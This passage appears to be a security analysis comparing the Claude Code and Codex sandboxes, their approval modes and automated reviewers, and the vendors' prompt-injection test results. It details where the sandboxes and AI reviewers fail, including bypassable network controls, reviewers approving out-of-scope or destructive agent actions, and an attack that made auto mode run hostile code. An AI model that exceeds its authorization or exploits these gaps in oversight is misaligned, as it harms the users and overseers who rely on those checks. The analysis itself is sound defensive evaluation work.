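On Windows computers, the Claude Code sandbox runs only in WSL2, Microsoft's Linux environment for Windows. In May 2026 Anthropic described native support as planned, but in late November it was still telling Windows users in its documentation to choose WSL2, a container or a virtual machine. If a company sets `failIfUnavailable` on all its computers, Claude Code will no longer start on native Windows.

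Codex has a native Windows sandbox. Wiesen's account of building it, which InfoQ (2026) covered in June, explains the reasoning behind a sandbox more fully than any of the reference pages. When he joined the team in September 2025, Windows users could either approve nearly every command or give Codex full access. Microsoft's existing options were unsuitable. One, a disposable virtual machine, offered strong protection but kept the agent away from the user's actual files and tools, and wasn't available on home editions of Windows.

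The first version of the sandbox from Wiesen's team controlled writes by giving the sandbox its own identity in Windows' permission system. A write succeeded only if both the user and the sandbox identity had permission. The network control was much weaker. The sandbox set environment variables that sent traffic to a dead address, and put dummy versions of some network programs ahead of the real ones in the search path. Ordinary tools failed to connect, as intended, but any program could ignore the variables and open a connection itself. Wiesen calls this protection "advisory" and says it wasn't designed to withstand hostile code.

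The replacement runs commands under one of two new Windows accounts, and a firewall rule blocks all outbound traffic from one of them. Setting this up requires administrator rights. The separate accounts caused an unexpected problem, because one Windows user normally can't read another's files and the team wanted the sandbox to read whatever the real user could. The setup program solves this by granting the new accounts access to the user's folder. OpenAI therefore chose to give Codex broad read access so that the agent could do its job, even though the separate Windows accounts would have prevented much of it.

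OpenAI recommends the version without administrator rights as a fallback when company policy blocks the stronger setup, but acknowledges that this version is weaker. "Network off by default" can therefore mean a firewall rule on one Windows computer and a considerably weaker barrier on another, and the difference may depend on whether an IT department approved the installation.

### Cloud sessions

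In the cloud, both vendors isolate the agent automatically. Codex runs in a container that OpenAI manages. The container has network access while it installs the project's libraries, then goes offline before the agent starts unless the customer enables internet access. Claude Code runs in a virtual machine that Anthropic manages, with a proxy that allows access to a default list of sites. Codex has stricter network defaults, but a virtual machine is usually a stronger barrier than a container because it has its own kernel, the core of the operating system.

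Anthropic routes Git commands from Claude Code's cloud sessions through a proxy that checks the login token, the branch name and the destination repository. This control is narrower than a list of permitted sites because it can distinguish the user's GitHub repository from an attacker's. Some organizations route cloud sessions to their own servers, and Anthropic says the customer is then responsible for isolation, network limits and Git credentials.

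### How OpenAI configures Codex for its own staff

OpenAI (2026) published parts of its internal Codex configuration in May. The configuration is useful to compare with the defaults because OpenAI knows the product's weaknesses and also relies on it for work.

Some settings are stricter than the defaults. Administrators let staff use only the read-only and workspace modes, not full access. Web search can use only OpenAI's cached index. Codex keeps its login credentials in the operating system's protected store, and users must sign in through the company's ChatGPT workspace. The company has also turned on the export of logs that include the text of users' prompts, which is off by default.

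Other settings in the example configuration are looser. A whole development folder is writable, so an agent working on one project could change others stored beside it. Commands can contact programs on the user's own machine. The configuration automatically allows access to OpenAI's sites and a Microsoft login service, blocks the text-sharing site Pastebin, and requires approval for unfamiliar sites. An automated reviewer handles some of the approval requests.

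Rules also let certain commands run outside the sandbox without approval. The published examples are commands that view GitHub pull requests and inspect Kubernetes, a system for running software on clusters of servers. OpenAI justifies these exceptions by saying the commands are read-only. Read-only commands can't delete a server, but they can still expose sensitive data.

OpenAI's experience suggests that even a vendor finds the default too restrictive for daily work. The company uses a central policy that allows specific exceptions and that staff can't loosen further. Customers who copy only the looser settings would lack that limit. The published extracts are examples, so readers can't use them to reconstruct the full policy or judge how well it has worked.

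### Why a list of features misleads

Claude Code and Codex both have an operating-system sandbox, control over network destinations, a way to protect credentials, and settings that administrators can enforce. The table below gives details that a checklist of these features would leave out. It combines Anthropic's documentation from October and November 2026 with OpenAI's from June to September.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
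|---|---|---|
| Default state | Sandbox off; unavailable on native Windows | Sandbox on, including on native Windows |
| Writing files | With the sandbox on: working folder, temporary folder and added folders | Workspace and temporary folders |
| Reading files | Nearly the whole computer | Nearly the whole computer |
| Network | With the sandbox on: approval for each new site | Off; if the user turns it on, open to all sites unless a separate proxy is also on |
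| Credentials | No built-in list; the user can block or mask chosen ones | The user can block chosen files with a beta feature |
| Exceptions | File and web tools, hooks, MCP servers, excluded commands, retries | Connectors, MCP servers, browser and desktop control, approved requests, commands allowed by rule |
| If the sandbox cannot start | Commands run without it unless a setting forbids this | macOS: Codex refuses the command. Linux: startup warning and fallback paths |
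| Stated limitations | Proxy doesn't inspect encrypted traffic by default; shell sandbox alone is insufficient for unattended work | Weaker fallback on Windows; site rules can't establish that a permitted site is trustworthy |
| Cloud version | Virtual machine with a default list of permitted sites | Container that goes offline before the agent starts |

Defaults matter most for people who never open the settings, and for them Codex offers more protection. For an organization with a security team, the exceptions and enforcement options may matter more. An administrator can require Claude Code's sandbox, stop Claude Code from running without it, forbid retries and lock the list of sites. That configuration could be tighter than a Codex installation where the network is on and users can choose full access. The documentation therefore supports a clear preference for Codex's default settings,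 but not a simple ranking of the two products.

The vendors deserve credit for documenting nearly every weakness described above, and a buyer who reads their pages carefully can learn where the protection stops. Anthropic says that its shell sandbox is not enough for fully unattended work, and recommends putting the whole program in a container, a virtual machine or the sandbox runtime. It also notes that no sandbox changes what the product sends to the model, so files that Claude reads still go to Anthropic or to another company that hosts the model.

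Anthropic has become more candid about its sandbox's limits. In May 2026, its sandbox page promised that even after a successful prompt injection, "the sandbox ensures your system remains secure". It also listed data theft through an attacker's server as impossible, although it warned further down about ways for data to leave. By October, Anthropic had removed the promise, and the page now introduces its limitations by saying that sandboxing "reduces risk but is not a complete isolation boundary". A buyer who read only the top of the May page would have formed a false impression and might still be relying on it.

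### What the name of an engine tells a buyer

Vendors often name the isolation software they use, and a buyer who recognizes the name may be reassured. In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) measured how much a buyer can learn from the name by comparing five products for running AI-generated code, each built on a different isolation engine. The comparison did not include Claude Code, Codex, Seatbelt or bubblewrap, so the results are about engines and products in general.

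The products fall into three types. A container shares the host computer's kernel. A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel. The engine gVisor puts a substitute kernel, written as an ordinary program, between the code and the host's kernel. Andronchik and Lokhmakov installed all five products on one Linux server with their default settings and recorded how many kinds of request each engine made to the host's kernel. An engine that makes fewer kinds of request generally exposes less of the kernel to attack. They also counted how many kernel features code inside each sandbox could reach, out of 14 associated with past escapes or privilege gains.

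| Product | Engine | Type | Kinds of kernel request, light and heavy workload | Risky features within reach, of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arrakis | Cloud Hypervisor | MicroVM | 5 and 8 | 12 |
| e2b | Firecracker | MicroVM | 13 and 13 | 7 |
| microsandbox | libkrun | MicroVM | 22 and 25 | 11 |
| gVisor | runsc | Substitute kernel | 33 and 41 | 5 |
| daytona | runc | Container | 57 and 62 | 11 |

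The three types separate cleanly by number of kernel requests, with microVMs lowest and the container highest. They don't separate cleanly by number of risky features, though Andronchik and Lokhmakov conclude that they do on every architectural measure. Two of the microVMs do no better than the container on this count, and gVisor does best. The count for arrakis is high, at 12, partly because it gives code inside the sandbox access to the host's virtualization interface. Whether code can exploit a feature it reaches also depends on the kernel version inside the sandbox and on other defences, so the count doesn't prove that arrakis is easier to escape from than a container. It does show that "microVM" covers products with very different exposure.

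The engine in arrakis filters kernel requests on 32 of its 33 threads, which do the security-critical work. The main thread has no filter, so a quick inspection would wrongly suggest that the product lacks one.

The age of the engine version mattered at least as much as the type of engine. Engine developers usually had a fix ready on the day a coordinated disclosure became public, but some products took far longer to adopt new versions. When the study appeared in May 2026, arrakis was still using an engine version from February 2025. The default engine in the self-hosted edition of e2b had not changed for 399 days, even though newer builds existed. Outsiders couldn't determine which version e2b's cloud service used. A buyer who knew only that e2b uses Firecracker, a well-regarded engine, would not know about this delay.

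On Linux, Claude Code relies on the bubblewrap package installed on the user's machine, and Codex prefers that package, so the age of bubblewrap depends largely on the machine. For cloud use, Anthropic's pages describe a virtual machine and OpenAI's describe a container. Neither company's pages give an engine version, so their customers, like those of e2b's cloud service, can't tell from the documentation how old the engine is.

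Andronchik and Lokhmakov also caution that a lack of published vulnerabilities doesn't show that software is safe. The engine in microsandbox had none, but they found no continuous automated testing or academic study of it, so they left it out of the ranking on that measure. They decline to combine their six measures into one score, and they assume a single organization running untrusted code on its own servers. The study excludes attacks between customers of a shared cloud service and attacks on the software that manages the sandboxes. For a code-executing agent, that software includes the harness, which decides whether a command enters the sandbox.

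## Approval prompts and the automated reviewers that stand in for them

Claude Code used to ask the user before running most commands. According to the November 2026 version of Anthropic's *Permission modes*, new sessions in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code now start in auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions instead. Codex sends approval requests to the user unless the user or an administrator switches on a similar reviewer. Both vendors argue that people approve too many requests without reading them properly. Outsiders have measured much higher error rates for the automated reviewers than the vendors publish, though on harder cases.

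### What triggers a prompt

In Manual mode, Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Codex asks less often, mainly when an action would exceed the limits of its sandbox, but also before some calls to outside tools. OpenAI requires approval for every call that a tool labels as destructive, so this safeguard depends on the labels being accurate.

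Both products have modes that reduce or remove the prompts.

| Product | Mode | What happens without asking the user |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Manual (`default` in settings files) | Mostly reading |
| Claude Code | `acceptEdits` | File edits and common file commands, including deletion, in the working folder |
| Claude Code | `plan` | Research; source edits normally wait until the user approves a plan |
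| Claude Code | `auto` | Whatever the rules or the automated reviewer allow |
| Claude Code | `dontAsk` | Only actions that need no approval or have it in advance; the rest fail |
| Claude Code | `bypassPermissions` | Nearly everything |
| Codex | Auto preset | Edits and commands inside the sandbox |
| Codex | Auto-review | The same, and a second model answers most requests to go further |
| Codex | Approval policy `never` | Whatever the chosen sandbox allows |
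| Codex | `--yolo` | Everything, with no sandbox |

The names of approval modes can mislead. Codex's "Auto" preset leaves approvals to the user, while Claude Code's auto mode leaves them to a model. Claude Code's settings files still call manual mode `default`, although most interactive sessions no longer start in it. Claude Code's `dontAsk` mode sounds permissive but is one of the strictest.

The riskiest modes have clearer labels. Claude Code's flag for skipping checks is `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, and the full name of Codex's is `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox`.

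### Approval fatigue

In October 2025 Anthropic warned of "approval fatigue", in which users click "approve" so often that they stop paying attention. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives 97%. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval.

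Most approval requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it reviews, and OpenAI presents that rate as a sign that the reviewer works well.

Better evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, which probably made them less careful than they would be at work. The decline over a session looks like fatigue, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked through prompts fastest.

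Many users also turn off some or all approval prompts. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions started in the mode that bypasses permissions. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule to allow some shell commands automatically. Anthropic also reports that 5% allow every command and another 43% allow interpreters such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can do almost anything. It's unclear whether those two figures are shares of all users or only of users with rules.

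Some OpenAI staff have similar habits. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a "sizable minority" let Codex run any command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox. One configuration file always allowed Codex to start an unrestricted copy of itself.

### Codex's auto-review

With auto-review, the agent keeps the same sandbox and the same limits, and only the reviewer changes. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, in its May 2026 version, lists the requests that go to the second model:

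- commands that need to run outside the sandbox
- network connections that the sandbox blocks
- edits outside the writable folders
- calls to outside tools that need approval
- visits to new websites with the browser feature

Anything the sandbox already permits runs without review, so auto-review won't stop an agent from deleting the project's own source files.

The reviewer is itself a Codex agent. It reads a shortened transcript with the user's messages and relevant tool results, and it can run read-only checks. It looks for attempts to send private data to untrusted destinations, search for credentials, weaken security broadly or persistently, or do irreversible damage. OpenAI's policy allows low-risk and medium-risk actions, blocks critical-risk ones, and allows high-risk ones only if the user has given enough authorization and no rule forbids them.

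If the review fails or returns an answer Codex can't read, the action doesn't run. A timeout also stops the action, but Codex tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't mean the action was unsafe. After a refusal, Codex gives the agent the reason and tells it to find a safer approach, not a workaround. Three refusals in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews in a turn, end the turn. The user can approve a refused action for one retry, but the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse.

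### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic released auto mode as a research preview on 24 March 2026 and made it generally available on 10 July (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). From 14 August it was the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and by November it was the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. Scripted runs normally still start in Manual mode, as do sessions in organizations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Administrators can turn auto mode off.

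Claude Code's local sandbox is off by default, so for users who haven't changed the settings, the automated reviewer may be the main safeguard that keeps a mistaken command from affecting the rest of the computer.

Auto mode first suspends the user's broadest rules, such as permission to run any Python command, and applies the rest. It then lets the agent read files and edit most files in the working folder without review. Most other actions go to the reviewer, which Anthropic calls a classifier. In the design Anthropic described in March, the classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans toward blocking. If it flags an action, it reviews the action again, reasoning step by step before it decides.

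Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. It also withholds tool results, where an attacker's text is most likely to appear. A separate check scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious content. Without the tool results, the classifier may be unable to determine where a detail came from. For example, if the agent tries to cancel a numbered job, the classifier can't see the query result that shows who owns it. The classifier can also still be exposed to outside text, because it reads the project's `CLAUDE.md` instruction file, which a stranger may have written.

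Anthropic lists dozens of actions that the classifier blocks by default, including production deployments, mass deletion of cloud storage and removal of security tests. Users can clear many of these blocks, but only by naming the specific action and what makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" isn't enough to let the agent overwrite a shared branch's history. The classifier also treats an instruction such as "don't push" as a block, but the instruction can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

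When the classifier returns no usable verdict, Claude Code blocks the action. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking the user. In a scripted run with no user to ask, the agent skips the action and keeps working.

### Published error rates

A reviewer can wrongly allow a risky action or wrongly block a harmless one, and making it stricter usually makes the first error less common and the second more common. Both vendors have published figures for both errors.

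| Reviewer and date | Test set | Size | Wrongly allowed | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, March | Real tool calls by Anthropic staff | 10,000 | | 0.4% |
| Auto mode, March | Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | 17% | |
| Auto mode, March | Synthetic attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 5.7% | |
| Auto mode, August | The dangerous commands from the tester study | 1,053 | 11% | |
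| Auto mode, August | Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company | Not given | 7% | |
| Auto-review, April | Requests that OpenAI staff had approved | Not given | | 0.9% |
| Auto-review, April | Synthetic actions beyond what the user wanted | Not given | 9.7% | |
| Auto-review, April | Synthetic prompt injections, three attack categories | Not given | 0.7% | |

Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number", and it is the most informative figure here because the actions came from real sessions. But it is based on about nine misses out of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic also used the same 52 actions to tune the first stage and compare designs, so the miss rate may be higher on new cases. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed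 to.

OpenAI's 0.7% covers attacks that run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. When Trębacz and colleagues count every category, including destructive deletion and data tampering, the rate rises to 9.8%, though they say most of the additional misses weren't serious. The 0.9% is calculated as if the employees' approvals were correct, but a reviewer that agrees with a careless approval may be wrong.

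Suppose a team's agents attempt 10,000 actions in a month and 100 of them are risky. At Anthropic's March rates, auto mode would block 83 of the risky actions and allow 17. It would also block about 40 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so roughly a third of its blocks would be mistakes. Even if only ten actions were risky, there would be about an 84% chance that it allowed at least one, assuming independent errors. The figure of 100 risky actions is made up because neither vendor says how common they are.

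In the tester study, auto mode allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, while the testers approved 910. The testers caught only six of the 116, so having them also review the commands auto mode allowed would have added very little protection. But Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who manually reviews every action carefully, and in August it still recommended human review of high-stakes changes to production systems.

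Anthropic's evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Anthropic also commissioned a prompt-injection test from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. This is little evidence of the reviewer's effect, because the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against the latest Claude models without it. In the same test, OpenAI's reviewer cut the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%.

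### Where outside tests find the reviewers weak

Vague requests produce some of the worst results. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 routine tasks, such as cancelling old jobs, many of which left the exact targets unclear. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 unsafe actions (81%). In 51 of those cases, the agent edited a file in the project, which auto mode doesn't send to the classifier. The agent could "cancel" a job this way because the test environment kept its lists of jobs and stored files in the project, which many real systems don't do. Among the actions the classifier did review, which are a fairer measure of its judgment, it allowed 70% of the unsafe ones and blocked 32% of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues caution against comparing their rates with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side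 by side.

Newer versions still did poorly on these tasks in November. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reviewers approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 78 of 84 (93%) in Codex and 28 of 35 in Alibaba's Qwen Code. The samples are small, and when the researchers resubmitted the same 24 actions to Claude Code's reviewer, it approved 10 one time and 16 another. They had set Codex to review commands that run inside the sandbox, which it doesn't do by default, so 93% isn't the error rate of an ordinary Codex installation.

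It's debatable how many of these approvals were reviewer errors. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete stale files without saying whose, and the answer key permitted deleting only the user's own. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions across the three products, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. A user looking at a prompt might have recognized a colleague's files, but the reviewer had no access to the rule. Many of these approvals were still mistakes by the stricter standard Anthropic sets for its own classifier, which should treat anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise.

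The reviewers did much better when the request stated the agent's limits. Yang and colleagues added a sentence to each request naming the environment, owner and component the agent could touch. The reviewers then approved 8% of the same out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 20% in Qwen Code and 20–26% in Codex. They also blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents repeated the full tasks with the extra sentence, none attempted an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. However, the researchers wrote these sentences from the answer key, and a real user may forget a restriction or not know it.

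Some of Codex's remaining errors result from its policy. In one run, its reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorized but only medium-risk, and approved 16 of them.

Clear instructions can't help when the danger is in code the reviewer hasn't seen, such as a script that an ordinary build command starts. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks with harm hidden this way. With Anthropic's auto mode on, 62.7% of them ended in harm. Harm fell to 6.9% when they replaced auto mode's classifier with their own system, Caper, which runs each command in a disposable copy of the environment and shows the reviewer what changed. Both reviewers used the same OpenAI model, so Caper's advantage comes from seeing the command's effects. Anthropic uses a different model by default, so 62.7% may not be auto mode's normal rate. Wu and colleagues didn't test Caper against attackers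 who try to detect the copy and behave well inside it.

Outsiders can inspect Codex's reviewer more easily because OpenAI publishes its code and default policy. Anthropic hasn't released the source of auto mode, so *Ajar* (2026), a study of agent defences, had to test it inside Claude Code and could score only the actions that the agent's own model proposed.

The day after Anthropic announced the new default, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) agreed in a blog post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, that auto mode was better than constant prompts, but he wanted more independent confirmation of its resistance to prompt injection. Later that month the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack that got Claude Code to run hostile code in auto mode about 80% of the time. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, notes that this wasn't a classic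 prompt injection, because the model never followed an attacker's instructions. The result therefore doesn't directly contradict the Trajectory Labs figure, but it shows how much that figure leaves out. In a few runs Claude noticed the compromise and tried to stop the hostile program, but auto mode blocked it from doing so.

*Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic replied that the behaviour was working as designed. The reply is consistent with the documentation, which warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety", but it gives customers little reason to expect a fix. Like Anthropic, Rehberger advises isolating unattended agents. He also recommends restricting their network access and keeping credentials out of their reach.

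## Prompt-injection results that vendors publish

Anthropic has published attack success rates ranging from zero to 91% for its 2026 models. Much of that variation comes from how the company ran each test. In September, it reported two coding tests that used the same 40 scenarios. About 3% of one attacker's attempts against Claude Opus 5 succeeded, compared with 91% of a better-trained attacker's.

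Anthropic's system cards include most of the test details a buyer needs to interpret these figures, with separate results for coding, computer use (clicking and typing in a graphical interface) and browser use. When Anthropic released its February results, VentureBeat treated it as the only AI developer to have quantified the problem. OpenAI has since published prompt-injection figures for Codex's automated reviewer, but they measure something different.

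### Attempts and scenarios

Anthropic tests coding and computer use with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that combines search, machine learning and human insight to find prompt injections that succeed. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a coding test with 40 scenarios and 200 attempts at each. The two share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 is generally available with extra safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 goes to vetted partners without some of those safeguards.

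Anthropic reports two rates for each test: the share of all attempts that succeeded, and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt did. The two can move in opposite directions. Against Mythos 5, 0.45% of coding attempts succeeded, and 8 of the 40 scenarios had at least one success. With additional safeguards on, the attempt rate fell to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with a success rose to 11, because some had gone from no successes in 200 attempts to one. Anthropic found that the increase was well within what chance would produce.

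Which rate matters more depends on the attacker. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an attacker who sends one email with hidden instructions to a thousand inboxes. The attempt rate is more useful here because it gives the expected number of victims, whether or not the attempts are independent. In the card's original coding test, 2.05% of attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded with safeguards on, so a thousand similar sessions would produce about 20 successes. The scenario rate better describes the risk from an attacker who targets a single company and can keep rewriting the text until it works.

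### Why the simple formula fails

If each attempt independently has the same probability p of success, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) reports results that differ greatly from this formula's predictions.

In the computer-use test, a single attempt against Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the attacker reached 78.6% of its goals. The model used extended thinking, a setting in which it reasons at length before acting, and had no added safeguards. With safeguards on, the figures were 9.7% and 57.1%.

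With p at 17.8%, the formula gives a 79% chance of at least one success after eight attempts and 86% after ten. The chance of 200 straight failures would be about 1 in 10^17. But the real attacker's success rate after 200 attempts was no higher than the formula gives for eight.

The scenarios must therefore have differed in difficulty. In February, Anthropic didn't say how many scenarios it used, but its later computer-use tests have 14, and 78.6% is 11 out of 14. In the other three scenarios, apparently all 200 attempts failed, which would be practically impossible if each attempt had a 17.8% chance of success. If the success rate in those three was close to zero, the average in the other 11 was about 23%.

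Suppose that attempts succeed 40% of the time in half the scenarios and never in the rest. The average success rate per attempt is 20%, from which the formula gives an 89% success rate after ten attempts, but the attacker can never break more than half the scenarios. Applying the formula to an average rate overstates the true average across scenarios whenever their rates differ and the attacker has more than one attempt. Otherwise the two are equal.

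The shortfall can't be explained by the attacker learning from earlier attempts, because learning should make later attempts more successful. An attacker that kept repeating the same idea after it failed could produce the shortfall, but only if that idea worked in some scenarios and not in others.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports that 0.54% of 2,800 prompt-injection attempts in computer-use tests succeeded with thinking on and no added safeguards. All of the roughly 15 successes were in one of the 14 scenarios. If the scenarios had been equally vulnerable, about nine would have had at least one success. The success rate was roughly 7.5% in the weak scenario and zero in the other 13, so the published average doesn't describe any of the scenarios. Anthropic doesn't say what happens in the weak one, so customers can't tell whether their own work resembles it.

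### Computer use from February to September

The computer-use results are the closest thing in the cards to a trend. All the figures below are for models with thinking on.

| Month and model | Attempts that succeeded, no added safeguards | Scenarios broken | Attempts that succeeded, safeguards on | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February, Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 11 of 14 (inferred) | 9.7% | 8 of 14 (inferred) |
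| June, Mythos 5 | 0.82% | 4 of 14 | 0.46% | 3 of 14 |
| July, Opus 5 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| September, Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |

The attempt rate without added safeguards fell by a factor of about 250 in seven months. Anthropic wrote in February that all its future reports would use the same strengthened attacker, so much of the fall is probably real. The test is small, though, and Anthropic advised caution about small differences between models. The test also measures resistance to an attacker that Anthropic has known about for months. Anthropic says its models never see the browser test's environments during training, but doesn't give the same assurance when it describes the coding and computer-use scenarios.

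The February card also shows how much results depend on the attacker. Claude Opus 4.5 had already reached a 0% attack success rate against an earlier version of Shade, so Anthropic worked with Gray Swan on a stronger one. Opus 4.6 with extended thinking also scored 0% against the earlier version, even over 200 attempts, but on the same kind of task it looks highly vulnerable to the stronger version.

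Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 separately in coding and in a graphical interface, and strengthened the attacker only for computer use. VentureBeat compared the results, 0% in coding and 78.6% in a graphical interface, and wrongly attributed the difference to moving "that same attack" from one to the other. Graphical interfaces may well be harder to defend, but this comparison can't show whether they are.

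### Coding: a zero in February, a stronger attacker in September

No attack succeeded against Opus 4.6 in the February coding test, with or without thinking or added safeguards. The other percentages in that test are all consistent with 40 scenarios, the number in later cards. By June, attacks in the same type of test were succeeding against newer models. Against Claude Opus 4.8, 7.03% of attempts succeeded with thinking and 17.44% without it. At least one attempt succeeded in 23 of the 40 scenarios with thinking and in 38 without it.

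These results don't show that Opus 4.8 was weaker than Opus 4.6, because the attacker had probably changed. By June, Gray Swan had trained its coding attacker against a set of models that included Claude Sonnet 4.6, which isn't in the February results. Opus 4.6 isn't in the June table, and the cards don't show how it would have done.

Gray Swan trains Shade on the 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it unchanged on the newer models. Shade therefore has the unrealistic advantage of having trained on the exact test scenarios, but it can't adjust to the model Anthropic is testing. A fully adaptive attacker would train on the scenarios and also adjust to the model, and might do considerably better.

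For September, Gray Swan trained a stronger version, for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic published results for both versions. The table gives the share of successful attempts, with the number of broken scenarios out of 40 in brackets. "Probes" are Anthropic's checks for planted instructions in tool results.

| Model, thinking on | Original attacker, no probes | Original attacker, probes on | Stronger attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, probes on |
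|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31) | 2.05% (18) | 56.87% (38) | 12.80% (36) |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% (31) | 2.42% (20) | 86.87% (40) | 34.09% (39) |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% (27) | 0.39% (11) | 90.93% (40) | 18.21% (40) |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7) | 0.09% (5) | 19.47% (36) | 15.76% (35) |

The stronger attacker changes the models' ranking as well as their scores. Opus 5 looks more than three times as robust as Fable 5.1 against the original attacker, but Fable 5.1 does much better than Opus 5 against the stronger one.

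Probes cut the stronger attacker's success rate by four-fifths against Opus 5 but by only a fifth against Sonnet 5, although Anthropic writes that they reduce success rates "substantially across models". With thinking off, Sonnet 5's rate falls only from 40.30% to 37.51%. Even with probes on, the stronger attacker broke at least 35 of the 40 scenarios against every model. Probes make each attempt less likely to work, which helps against mass attacks, but they rarely stop an attacker who has 200 tries.

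Anthropic calls the stronger test a "highly permissive threat model" and doesn't consider the resulting rates realistic. It argues that real attackers don't know the details of the system they are attacking, and that each failed attempt increases their risk of detection. This argument is weaker for products that anyone can install, such as Claude Code, because an attacker can practise on a private copy, where the intended victim sees none of the failures, and then send only an attack that works. Despite its doubts, Anthropic plans to make the stronger test its main coding benchmark, which will make its future models look worse than the old test would.

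### When a different model answers

Most of the Fable results in that table describe an older model, Opus 4.8. The Fable models have classifiers that flag requests about cybersecurity and biology and pass them to the older model, to stop users from misusing the newer models' skills. Of the requests that received a valid response in the original coding test, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of those sent to Fable 5.1 and 99% of those sent to Fable 5.

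Anthropic did not foresee how its classifiers and the switch to other models would affect prompt injection. In June it tested only Mythos 5, saying that a test of Fable 5 would mix up the classifiers' effects with the model's own behaviour. It wrote that Fable 5 inherited the model's robustness, and that the classifiers and the switch added "an additional layer of protection on top". But Fable 5 did worse in the coding test. Its attempt rate was 9.70% in September, compared with 0.45% in June for Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model. Opus 5's rate rose from 0.56% in the July card to 2.68% in the September card, when the test allowed fallback and Opus 4.8 answered 57% of Opus 5's requests.

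No attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself in the original coding test, or on the 2,826 it answered in the stronger one. These requests weren't a random sample, though, because the classifier had already removed the ones that looked most like hacking, and those may have contained the most effective attacks. Customers also get the product with its fallback model, Opus 4.8. In the stronger test, about 64% of requests went to that model, including all the successful attacks, which implies a success rate of nearly 90% on it.

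Ordinary coding sessions probably trigger the classifier much less often than these scenarios do. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

The fallback remains in the current model, which Anthropic announced on 9 November in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). According to Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, most Claude applications still send flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. The new model's system card has its own section on prompt injection, which is listed in the table of contents of *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026). Customers should use that section's figures for Fable 5.2 instead of September's. For any Fable model, they also need to know what share of the test requests that model answered itself.

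### Browser use and the meaning of zero

Anthropic's browser test has changed at least twice this year. In February it had 389 scenarios, with ten attack texts for each. Against Opus 4.6 with extended thinking and no safeguards, 0.29% of attempts succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in about 2% of scenarios. Anthropic counted only attacks that the model saw, because an agent that never opens the malicious page hasn't resisted the attack.

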